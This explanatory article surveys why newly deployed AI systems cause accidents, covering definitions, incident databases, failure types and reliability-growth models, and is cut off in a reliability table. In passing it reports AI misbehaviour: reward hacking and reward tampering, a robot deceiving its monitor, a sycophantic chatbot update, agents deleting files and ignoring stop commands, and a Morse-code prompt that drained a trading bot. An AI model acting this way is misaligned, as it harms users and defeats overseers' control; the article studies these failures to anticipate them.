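# Accidents in newly deployed AI systems: why they happen and how they are anticipated

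## What is an AI accident, and when does deployment begin?

An AI accident is harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system that nobody involved meant to cause. Examples include police arresting the wrong person after face-recognition software matches the wrong photograph, and a car crashing less than a second after its driver-assistance system hands control back to the driver. The behaviour of modern AI systems forms during training on data and is not written line by line, so developers find out what a system does largely by trying it. A newly deployed system has therefore been tried in little beyond its developer's tests. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces the failures that such tests miss to behaviour nobody designed, deliberate attacks and uses the developer did not anticipate.

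The best-known public record of such events is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that relies mostly on press reports. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorted a random sample of 200 entries by cause when the database held more than 1,200. In 89 of them, the AI system had made an error, malfunctioned, got worse over time or produced biased output. Such failures are the most common cause of the recorded harms, but the figure does not show how often AI systems fail in the world, because journalists favour striking stories.

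### Accident, misuse and near miss

A failure is any case in which a system does something other than what its developer or user wanted. Many failures are harmless, such as a chatbot giving the wrong date for a film. An accident is a failure that causes unintended harm. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm, against its developer's wishes. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, whether by accident or misuse. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions around it are unfavourable. For example, a loose stair carpet is a hazard, tripping on it without injury is a near miss, and tripping on it and breaking a hip is an accident.

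Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, imagine a phone app that checks for early skin cancer. It does very well in field tests, and millions of people use it to decide whether to see a doctor. Some years later, researchers notice thousands of extra late-stage diagnoses among Black patients, and hundreds of deaths. The developer had trained and tested the app mainly on data from northern Europe, and it misses many cancers on dark skin. Nobody intended this harm, so it is an accident. The hazard existed from the day of release, although there was no incident, in the sense of a reported event, until years later.

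Now suppose a fraudster has a chatbot write a letter in the style of a bank, and several pensioners send their savings to the address in it. The chatbot wrote a good letter, as its user asked. This is misuse, and an incident once somebody reports it, but no accident. (If the developer had trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, a safeguard failed as well. Hoffmann's categories overlap in just this way.)

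In the last case, an office worker asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to free some disk space. The agent tries to delete a folder that holds the only copy of the firm's accounts. A confirmation box appears, and the worker reads it and clicks "no". The agent failed but no harm followed, so this is a near miss. The hazard remains, because the agent can still delete files that nobody has backed up.

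Official definitions differ on whether the rescued accounts would count as an incident. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "incident" for actual harm and classifies near misses as "hazards", a term that covers events as well as states. The European Union's AI Act also requires that harm has already occurred for a "serious incident". California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, mostly does the same, but Sidhu and colleagues point out an exception. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, this must be reported even if no one is hurt, provided it happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) avoids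 the word "accident" so that the same method can cover deliberate misuse.

Incident counts also depend on whether one faulty model that misleads a thousand people is one incident or a thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this question as unsolved, and until someone settles it, totals from different databases are hard to compare.

People can still be to blame for an accident. Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, from harms no one could have foreseen, through negligence and recklessness, to malice. If the skin app's developer knew about the gap in the data and sold the app anyway, the missed cancers would still be unintended, but a court might find the company at fault. An accident can also happen without a malfunction. Starbucks used software to fit staff shifts to predicted customer traffic. The software did what the company had deployed it to do, but Hoffmann describes how it left workers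 with unsteady incomes and schedules that changed at short notice.

### The model and the system around it

"The AI" can refer to either a model or a system. A model is a program, usually formed by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models together with everything that makes them usable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

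For the purpose of understanding accidents, five parts of the surroundings matter most:

- the instructions that the deploying organisation gives the model;
- the tools it can operate, such as a web browser or a command line;
- the permissions that fix what those tools can reach;
- the users, with their habits and their degree of trust;
- the monitoring that might catch a mistake in time.

Changing any of these can turn the same model from safe to dangerous. In a bare chat window, the disk-cleaning model can at worst make a bad suggestion, which a person must read, copy and run before any file disappears. If the model is connected to the command line with administrator rights, the same text deletes the accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped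 a finished television season, which it could not have done with read-only access.

This is why an investigation that examines only the model will often miss the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and the agent's own "cognitive errors". The cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of harm, but they result from the other two. A remedy can address any of the three. For example, a company can filter its agent's inputs and also block the agent from websites known to carry malicious text.

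People who review an AI system's output can also fail to stop its errors. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch candidates who had sent someone else to take an English test that the British government accepted for visas. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS invalidated a flagged result. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97% of recordings over three years, a figure that should have alarmed anyone who looked at it. The reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.

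### How developers build, release and change an AI system

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote, while a modern AI model learns from examples. The model is a very large network of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. After enough rounds the network performs well, but its "rules" are spread over all the weights, so nobody can read them directly.

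The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the life of a general-purpose system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns broad patterns from text, images or sound. Post-training then adapts it for use, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, and the report does not count testing as a separate stage. Next, they combine the model with the other parts of the system, such as filters and tools. They then deploy the system, and afterwards monitor and update it.

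The last stage means that a system can be new several times. When a company retrains its model, rewrites the instructions or connects a new tool, it changes the system, and the evidence from earlier tests only partly applies to the changed version.

Each of these changes matters more with agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the term only for an AI that plans towards goals, carries out tasks with many steps and acts on its surroundings, such as by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. The international standards definition, reprinted in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions*, is loose enough that a thermostat nearly meets it. An agent consists of a model and software that gives the model the results of its last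 action and prompts it for the next one. A person usually decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent's actions may take effect without anyone reviewing them, and the agent then builds its next step on any mistake it has made.

### Where deployment begins

Deployment is any use in which a system's output or actions affect something outside the test. Public release is the most visible form of deployment, but it often comes after other forms. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them.

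Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They separate this from development, when the system is not yet operational. Once staff rely on the system for real work, it can do damage, and may well be able to do more than the public version. Companies often keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own researchers, and they may let an internal system read private code, write to it or start training runs. Employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers, which justifies relaxing some safeguards against misuse but not those against accidents, because a trusted employee's badly worded instruction can cause a serious mistake as easily as anyone else's. Outsiders see very little of internal deployment because there are no customers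 to complain or journalists to test the product.

The law only partly covers internal deployment. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", with a narrow exemption for systems that exist solely for scientific research. Apollo Research notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, though Kwon and Casper object that the law leaves key trigger words such as "extensively" undefined. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they also examined, would be enforced only once a system is released outside the company.

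Even a test can cause an accident if it isn't fully isolated from the working system. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) relays one developer's account. The developer had told Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten recovery tasks went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding the test copy, which contained 614 folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,500 files in under two minutes. About 7,300 of them were due to be deleted anyway, but 48,218 belonged to the working environment. The agent also destroyed much of the stored history from which the developer might have restored them.

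The agent here was a finished product, and the developer was using it to test other software. But a company testing an unreleased agent runs the same risk whenever its test environment connects to anything real, so whether something is still only a test depends on what it can affect. Test data can escape too. In another of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, an engineer at an electricity grid accidentally puts simulated figures into a public data feed during routine debugging. A power company's software treats the simulated surplus of electricity as real and shuts down several plants, which blacks out the region.

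### Risk as likelihood and severity

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose a firm's agent makes a formatting error in one task out of 100, which costs $5 to fix, and deletes an important folder in one task out of 100,000, which costs $20,000. The average cost per task is 5 cents for formatting errors and 20 cents for deletions, so deletions carry four times the risk even though they are a thousand times rarer. If the firm makes nightly backups, so that a lost folder costs only $200, the expected loss from deletions falls to 0.2 cents per task, although the model is just as likely to delete a folder as before.

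For a new system, the estimated likelihood of an accident is often little better than a guess, and the average loss is a poor guide when a single accident would kill someone or bankrupt the company. Even so, someone has to estimate both the likelihood and the severity of harm before anyone can judge whether a release is acceptable.

### Who can see a failure coming

No single party has all the information about a deployed system. The developer builds the model or system, and the deploying organisation puts it to use. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT. In Hoffmann's example, an insurance company offers its customers a chatbot that OpenAI has built on GPT-5, so OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the customers are the users. OpenAI knows how the model performed in tests, but the insurer is better placed to know which questions its customers ask and what a wrong answer about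 their cover would cost them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds cloud platforms and open-source projects to the parties involved with agents, and concludes that no single actor can ensure reliability.

Regulators can see incidents at many companies, provided that the companies report them. The EU's AI Act requires a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to be reported within two days, a death within ten, and other serious incidents within 15. Reports from users matter because automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

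Bystanders have the least say in whether an AI system is used on them. The AI Incident Database lists at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty face recognition, and the people arrested never chose to use the software. Other people depend on a system that someone else operates. When Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set hours of home care for people with disabilities, many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. The algorithm was mishandling conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it got the hours wrong for more than 19% of the people in the programme.

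## What kinds of failure do new AI systems show?

Engineers can prepare only for failures they can imagine, so researchers classify AI failures by cause. Arnold and Toner (2021) used three categories. In a failure of robustness, an unusual input makes the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system works well towards a goal that differs from what its designer or operator wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot properly monitor or control the system while it runs. Chatbots came into general use a year later, and two of their most common problems fit these categories less well. Language models make up facts in fluent prose, and people rely on AI systems more than is warranted.

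A single accident can involve several kinds of failure. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, a windstorm damages the sensors at a chemical plant. The control software misreads the faulty signals and keeps showing "safe". The operators have come to trust it, so they leave the exhaust vents open, and chlorine gas drifts towards the city.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Training makes a model accurate on its examples, but it does not determine how the model should handle inputs unlike any of them. The model still returns an answer, because it runs the same calculation on any input, and often nothing marks the answer as a guess. Distribution shift is the engineering term for a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use.

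Distribution shift can spoil a good test result even though the model stays the same. Take the skin cancer app from the previous section, and suppose that it judges 95% of photographs of light skin correctly but only 60% of photographs of dark skin. If 95% of the test photographs show light skin, the app scores

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 93%.

In a city where half the users have dark skin, it scores

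0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% ≈ 78%.

The developer's 93% was accurate for the test but poorly predicted how the app would perform in the city. Even the 78% doesn't show how badly the app works for half of its users.

Models can also fail when the language of a question changes. On a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning, several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. A change of framing can reduce accuracy as much. The report also describes a test of whether models can tell knowledge from belief. Models did well when a false statement was presented as another person's belief, but when it was presented as the user's own, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%.

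Machines that move around in public also encounter unfamiliar inputs. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review by an editor of the AI Incident Database, lists a driverless Zoox taxi that reportedly drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026. A recall over the detection of heavy smoke followed. In March, delivery robots from two companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and at least one of them had reportedly failed to detect the glass. Smoke and glass are common, but a fleet can travel many miles before it encounters either in a place where it causes an accident.

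The shift can also build up within one conversation. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) cite tests in which models that behaved safely on single questions became less safe over many turns, especially when they could use tools. A developer who tests one question at a time therefore learns little about how a model will behave after a thousand messages.

Attackers deliberately search for inputs that make AI systems fail. Arnold and Toner recount that researchers have made vision systems miss stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. According to Atherton, in May 2026 a user of the social network X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to hand over $200,000 in digital tokens. That was misuse, but it exploited the same weakness that causes accidents, which is that nobody knows how a system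 will behave on untested inputs.

### The wrong target

Most machine-learning systems need a target that a computer can measure, so the developer picks a number, such as clicks, profit, travel time or a user's rating, to stand for what people want. Training then favours whatever improves that number, and the system will sacrifice anything the number leaves out for even a small gain.

Suppose software at a power company chooses between two plans for the day. Plan A earns $100,000 and causes $10,000 of wear on the turbines. Plan B earns $120,000 and causes $80,000 of wear. After the cost of wear, A leaves the company with $90,000 and B leaves it with $40,000. If the software's target is earnings alone, it picks B.

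In mild weather, running the turbines hard may bring in no extra money, so the two targets lead to the same plan and nobody notices the omission. Arnold and Toner imagine a record heat wave in which prices soar and the software shifts production between plants to profit from them. In the fifth week, dozens of turbines break down and cause blackouts. Until then, the system has looked like a great success. More computing power would not have prevented this, because a better optimiser finds plans like B faster.

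A real accident in Spokane, Washington, may have had a cause of this kind. In January 2026, an onboard navigation system reportedly sent a double-decker bus to a low bridge, and seven people were hurt, according to Atherton's roundup for February to April. A route-finder that seeks the quickest road and ignores the vehicle's height would make this mistake. In 2021, Arnold and Toner described a similar failure, in which navigation apps direct drivers onto side streets that are empty because a wildfire is approaching.

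Instructions to agents can go wrong in the same way. The maintainers of a software project had set aside a small task for a new contributor to learn from. An AI agent reportedly came across the task and completed it. The written task described what to build, but its purpose was to teach somebody.

Reward hacking is an extreme case, in which a system meets its objective as specified but defeats its purpose. Arnold and Toner mention a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points, and a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it had done its task. Chatbots can develop a milder version because developers train them partly on users' approval, and people often approve of flattery. This is how an update to GPT-4o came to praise almost anything. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which language models went further and tampered with their own reward.

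Arnold and Toner hoped that developers would catch most reward hacking in tests. They also expected that, with enough copies of a system running in enough places, even the rarest malfunctions would eventually occur.

### Monitoring and control

Whatever the cause of a failure, people can limit the harm if they notice it, work out what is happening and stop the system in time. In an assurance failure, at least one of these steps fails.

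A failure is hard to notice when the output looks normal, and hard to understand because nobody can read a model's rules directly. It is often hard to stop because the system acts so quickly. The programming agent described in the previous section deleted about 55,500 files in under two minutes, or more than 460 a second, which was too fast for its user to read the file names, let alone object to any of the deletions.

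An AI system sometimes carries on after a person objects. Atherton's roundup for May to July records a February 2026 case in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), despite commands to stop. A typed "stop" is a weaker control than it seems, because a language model receives it as more text to weigh with the rest, whereas a power switch works regardless of what the machine is computing.

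For this reason, Kasneci and Kasneci want the model only to propose actions, and separate software to decide whether to carry them out. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, a person would confirm medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones would need a check through an independent channel. In the disk-cleaning example from the previous section, the confirmation box provided a check outside the model.

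### Fluent fabrication

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. When the training data repeats a fact thousands of times, the likely continuation is usually true. With obscure facts, the model has often learned the form much better than the content. American court citations, for example, give two parties' names, a volume, a page, a court and a year in a very regular form. A model can fill in that form perfectly for a case that never took place. It produces true and false citations by the same process, so the false ones look just as convincing.

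Language models sometimes give false answers that read like true ones, which researchers call hallucination. It could count as a robustness failure, because the model knows too little about the topic, or as a specification failure, because the model was trained to produce likely text rather than true text. The danger, which neither category captures, is that the question may be ordinary and the answer shows none of the signs, such as hesitation or clumsy wording, by which people usually recognise a guess.

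In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) discusses the case alongside two sets of tests. General-purpose models hallucinated in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about federal cases. Research tools that two large legal publishers had built for lawyers did better, but each still hallucinated in more than 17% of queries. Those tests used older models, but Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models in a newer test of factual accuracy. Such rates depend heavily on how hard the questions are and how the test treats "I don't know", so they do not show how often a chatbot misleads people in everyday use.

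Lawyers have been warned since *Mata*, but the errors continue, including at organisations with the means to check. Atherton lists an emergency bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in April 2026 and two extradition appeals in which Britain's Crown Prosecution Service reportedly cited cases that did not exist. An Indian tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents in its own decision. In one American case, false quotations reportedly came from CoCounsel, a product made for legal research. Outside the courts, South Africa's draft national policy on AI reportedly contained made-up references.

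A common way to reduce fabrication is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and then writes its answer from what it finds. But Kasneci and Kasneci warn that retrieval can increase misplaced confidence. The system may cite a real document that doesn't support the claim, and a reader who sees a genuine source is less likely to open it.

### Relying on a system too much

The harm from a false citation depends on whether anybody checks it. People check less as they see a system work well. This is reasonable up to a point, but ordinary use gives them very little information about rare, serious errors.

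Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake once in 500 tasks. About 82% of users will see no such mistake in 100 tasks (0.998^100), and many of them will stop checking. An organisation that gives the assistant 10,000 tasks a day will have about 20 serious mistakes daily. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. They fear that people will discover this gap only in a case with grave consequences.

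Arnold and Toner treat excessive trust as part of assurance, since a trusting operator stops monitoring. But excessive trust can turn any kind of error into an accident, and a system's good performance alone can lead to it. In their ambulance scenario, software works brilliantly for two months, then on New Year's Day starts sending patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software has made strange decisions before that turned out well.

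In October 2025, West Midlands Police in England reportedly relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot in a decision about banning supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. A Tennessee woman reportedly spent months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota after a face-recognition error. Atherton lists both cases, along with one from February 2026 in which a sepsis alert, reportedly from an AI system, prompted hospital staff to prepare intravenous fluids for a patient on dialysis. Fluids are a standard treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but they can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys cannot remove them. A clinician stepped in, so the case was a near miss.

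Members of the public consult chatbots without a clinician beside them. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share of a year earlier. About 72% of those users had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey and adds that, as of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder.

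### One fault in many copies

A careless driver endangers the people near one car, but Arnold and Toner point out that a flaw in image-recognition software can cause a crash in any car of a fleet that runs it. Every copy of the software has the same weights, so all the cars are prone to the same mistakes.

When failures share a cause, the pattern of accidents changes even if the average number stays the same. Imagine 1,000 driverless taxis, each with a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. If the causes are independent, about ten taxis stop every day and the company tows them away. If all the breakdowns have one common cause, no taxis stop on about 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 stop in traffic on the remaining day. The average is ten breakdowns a day in both cases, but only the shared failure can block traffic across a city. A short trial would probably not reveal it.

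When many people depend on the same AI system, one failure can affect many of them at once. Atherton records that Baidu's robotaxis reportedly stopped in traffic in Wuhan during a system failure, stranding some passengers. Online services can fail on a larger scale. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. During the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, Google's warning system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the shaking, and because every phone depended on that estimate, millions of people did not receive urgent alerts.

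An update can introduce a fault for every user at once. In late December 2025, a change to Grok allowed users to make sexualised images of real women and children. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. The users meant to make the images, so this was misuse, but the update made it possible.

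The same property makes repairs easier. Once Zoox has taught one car to recognise heavy smoke, it can send the improvement to the rest, while human drivers have to learn separately. But it also undermines the popular safeguard of having a second AI model check the work of the first. If both come from the same base model, the checker may well share the blind spot.

### What incident databases record

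Incident databases give some idea of how common each kind of failure is in the public record. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Its editors added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. Atherton sorts the two latest batches by theme. The headings changed slightly between them, so the table merges some to make the batches comparable.

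| Type of incident | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence campaigns | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 |
| Agents, workflow software and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
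| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or bad advice | 9 | 11 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Profiling, pricing, employment and gambling | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

Scams, political fakes and sexual images make up more than 40% of each batch, and nearly all of them are misuse. Accidents are scattered across the other rows. The row for agents includes several deleted databases and an OpenAI test that spilled over into the systems of the company Hugging Face, but also ransomware and phishing. Some accidents also appear among the political entries. In one, Gemini and Grok reportedly told users that a genuine photograph of a graveyard showed an unrelated disaster.

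A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses a language model to classify the whole database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, about half of the incidents were intentional, and malicious actors are the largest category of risk. Failures and limitations of the AI systems themselves come second. In an earlier version of the tracker, the overwhelming majority of these were attributed to a lack of capability or robustness. Only 2% of all incidents happened before deployment, but this is weak evidence about safety inside AI companies because outsiders rarely see what happens there.

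The MIT AI Risk Repository's timeline also shows that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This does not necessarily mean that AI systems became more dependable, because a share can fall while the number of incidents behind it rises. If 40 of 100 incidents in one year are robustness failures, and 80 of 360 in a later year, the share drops from 40% to 22% although the failures have doubled. Incidents involving deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, videos or voices, have grown so fast that they would shrink the share of almost any other category. Booth notes that incidents with deepfake video since 2023 outnumber those with driverless vehicles, face recognition and content moderation combined.

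The classifications are uncertain. In a pilot study of ten incidents, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two human experts. The best models agreed with the experts' joint verdict about as well as the experts had agreed with each other. But the experts had agreed only weakly on the severity of harm, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

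The OECD's monitor takes a broader approach, drawing on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monthly number of incidents and hazards peaked at 435 in January 2026. By early December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries, many of which describe no AI failure. Entries from a single week include a warning about AI from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot, and two records of the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

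The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, others come and go, and others decline. These trends are useful evidence of what the press considers important, but a theme can decline either because the harm has become rarer or because editors no longer find it new.

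### Why the counts are not failure rates

A failure rate is a number of failures divided by a number of uses. Incident databases supply neither. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a count runs together, which can be written as a product:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Assuming the press reported the same share of harms in both years, harm per use fell by about 22% if AI use doubled, and rose by 55% if use stayed level. The count could also have risen because journalists paid more attention, with no change in use or harm per use. Atherton told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise.

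Only a small and uneven share of harms gets reported. News reports favour sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries over slow or widespread harm. Editors' choices also affect the counts. Between May and July 2026, Atherton went back through Kosovo's local press to find incidents the rest of the world had missed. Of the 25 political entries in that batch, 14 are about Kosovo. Without them, the category would have shrunk from 16 to 11. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

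Several groups are trying to correct for these distortions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses methods from the study of epidemics to estimate the usual delay between an event and its report. It also uses Google search data to distinguish a real rise in risk from a burst of public interest. The OECD divides its count by the number of all AI events in the news. An OECD (2026) conference presentation found that this rate was stable, and the monitor's website now describes it as declining. This method corrects for the volume of AI news, but news coverage of a product doesn't measure how many people use it.

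Mengesha and colleagues show how much the number of uses can matter. They studied how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Those entries covered two conversations in 2024 and between 10,000 and 110,000 in 2025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised whole groups of cases.

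They then made an estimate that didn't depend on news reports. They used published user numbers to work out how many Americans used chatbots each week. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied that share to users of all chatbots. They then multiplied the result by the share of poor responses, which they derived from OpenAI's tests. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

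| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

On these figures, the share of chatbot conversations that were harmful fell while the total number of harmful conversations grew. The share would matter most to a family deciding whether to trust a chatbot, but a health service planning for the consequences needs the total.

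The estimate is rough. It assumes that every chatbot responds as ChatGPT does, although companion apps, which are popular with teenagers, tend to agree with their users more. It also relies on a company's tests of its own product. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, they found a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. In the remaining cases, the data were inconclusive. The companies hold better data, but as of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini's users who have such conversations.

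## Do AI systems fail more often when they are new?

AI systems probably do fail more often per use when they are new, although the best evidence comes from medical devices, not chatbots or agents. A proper answer requires failure rates for systems of different ages, which incident databases do not supply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the date it cleared each AI-enabled medical device and keeps a database of recalls, so researchers can track recalls of those devices by age. Chatbots have no equivalent public register.

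### The bathtub curve

Engineers often plot a product's failure rate against its age as a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate starts high, falls to a low level, stays there for most of the product's life and climbs again as parts wear out. Many, but not all, electronic products follow this pattern.

The failure rate usually falls at first because weak units fail early. Suppose a factory ships 1,000 hard drives, and 100 of them have a bad solder joint. A bad drive has a 30% chance of failing in any month, and a good one has a 0.1% chance. About 31 drives, or 3.1%, fail in the first month. A year later, only one or two of the bad drives are still running, and the monthly failure rate has dropped to about 0.15%, even though no single drive has become more reliable. Some manufacturers run their products for a while before selling them, so that the weak ones fail in the factory.

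This explanation does not work for software, because every copy of a program is the same. A developer cannot test many copies and discard the weak ones. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of American defence equipment, notes that software gives the same result for the same inputs and does not wear out. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so two copies may answer differently, but each copy is equally likely to go wrong.

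### Finding faults and repairing them

Software can still become more reliable after release, because people find faults in its design and developers repair them. The most common faults appear first, since many users run into them, and a repair removes them from every copy. The remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find, so reliability improves more slowly.

A simple formula describes this process, which engineers call reliability growth:

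N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, λ (lambda) sets the scale, and β (beta) determines how the failure rate changes. Failures keep coming at the same rate if β is 1 and become rarer if it is less than 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, N(t) is the square root of t, so the system is expected to fail 10 times in the first 100 hours, 10 more times in the next 300, and 10 more in the 500 after that.

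The failure rate at any moment is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β−1), which here equals 0.5/√t. After 100 hours it is 0.05 failures an hour, or one every 20 hours. After 400 hours it is one every 40 hours, so halving the failure rate takes four times as much use. A β of 0.5 is realistic, since NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives typical industrial values equivalent to a β between 0.4 and 0.7.

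The formula assumes that somebody keeps making repairs. According to NIST's *NHPP power law*, the failure rate stays at its current level once repairs stop. An AI system is therefore unlikely to become more reliable with age if its developer ignores complaints after releasing it.

Failures come irregularly even when the underlying rate falls smoothly. NIST simulated 13 failures from the formula with a β of 0.4. The ninth came at time 3,427, the tenth at 11,871, and the last three by 15,053. An engineer might have thought the system was nearly perfect just before the tenth failure, or that it was deteriorating if they looked only at the last four.

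Some faults also survive for many years. *Good enough reliability models*, a post on the software research blog Shape of Code, plots how long 2,860 security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, lasted before developers fixed them. Developers fixed the flaws fastest in the first 1,000 days, but some lasted more than 16 years.

AI models probably fit the formula less well than ordinary programs. A programmer can often fix a fault by correcting one line, but a model's behaviour is spread over all its weights, so retraining it to stop one mistake may change its answers to unrelated questions. Developers can instead add a filter or an instruction around the model, which is quicker but leaves the weakness in place for any input that gets past it.

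### More failures at a lower rate

Software can also seem to become more reliable without any repairs. In *Reliability Growth in Software Products*, Jalote and Murphy (2004) studied three Microsoft products, using sales figures and the failures that customers reported to the support service. Microsoft released no new version of the first product, a programming environment, during the 11-month study, and by informal estimates fewer than 1% of users downloaded the small fixes. The numbers below are scaled to protect confidential data, so only the trend matters.

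| Month after release | Copies sold so far | Failures that month | Failures per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,618 | 367 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 19,003 | 853 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 46,210 | 805 | 0.017 |
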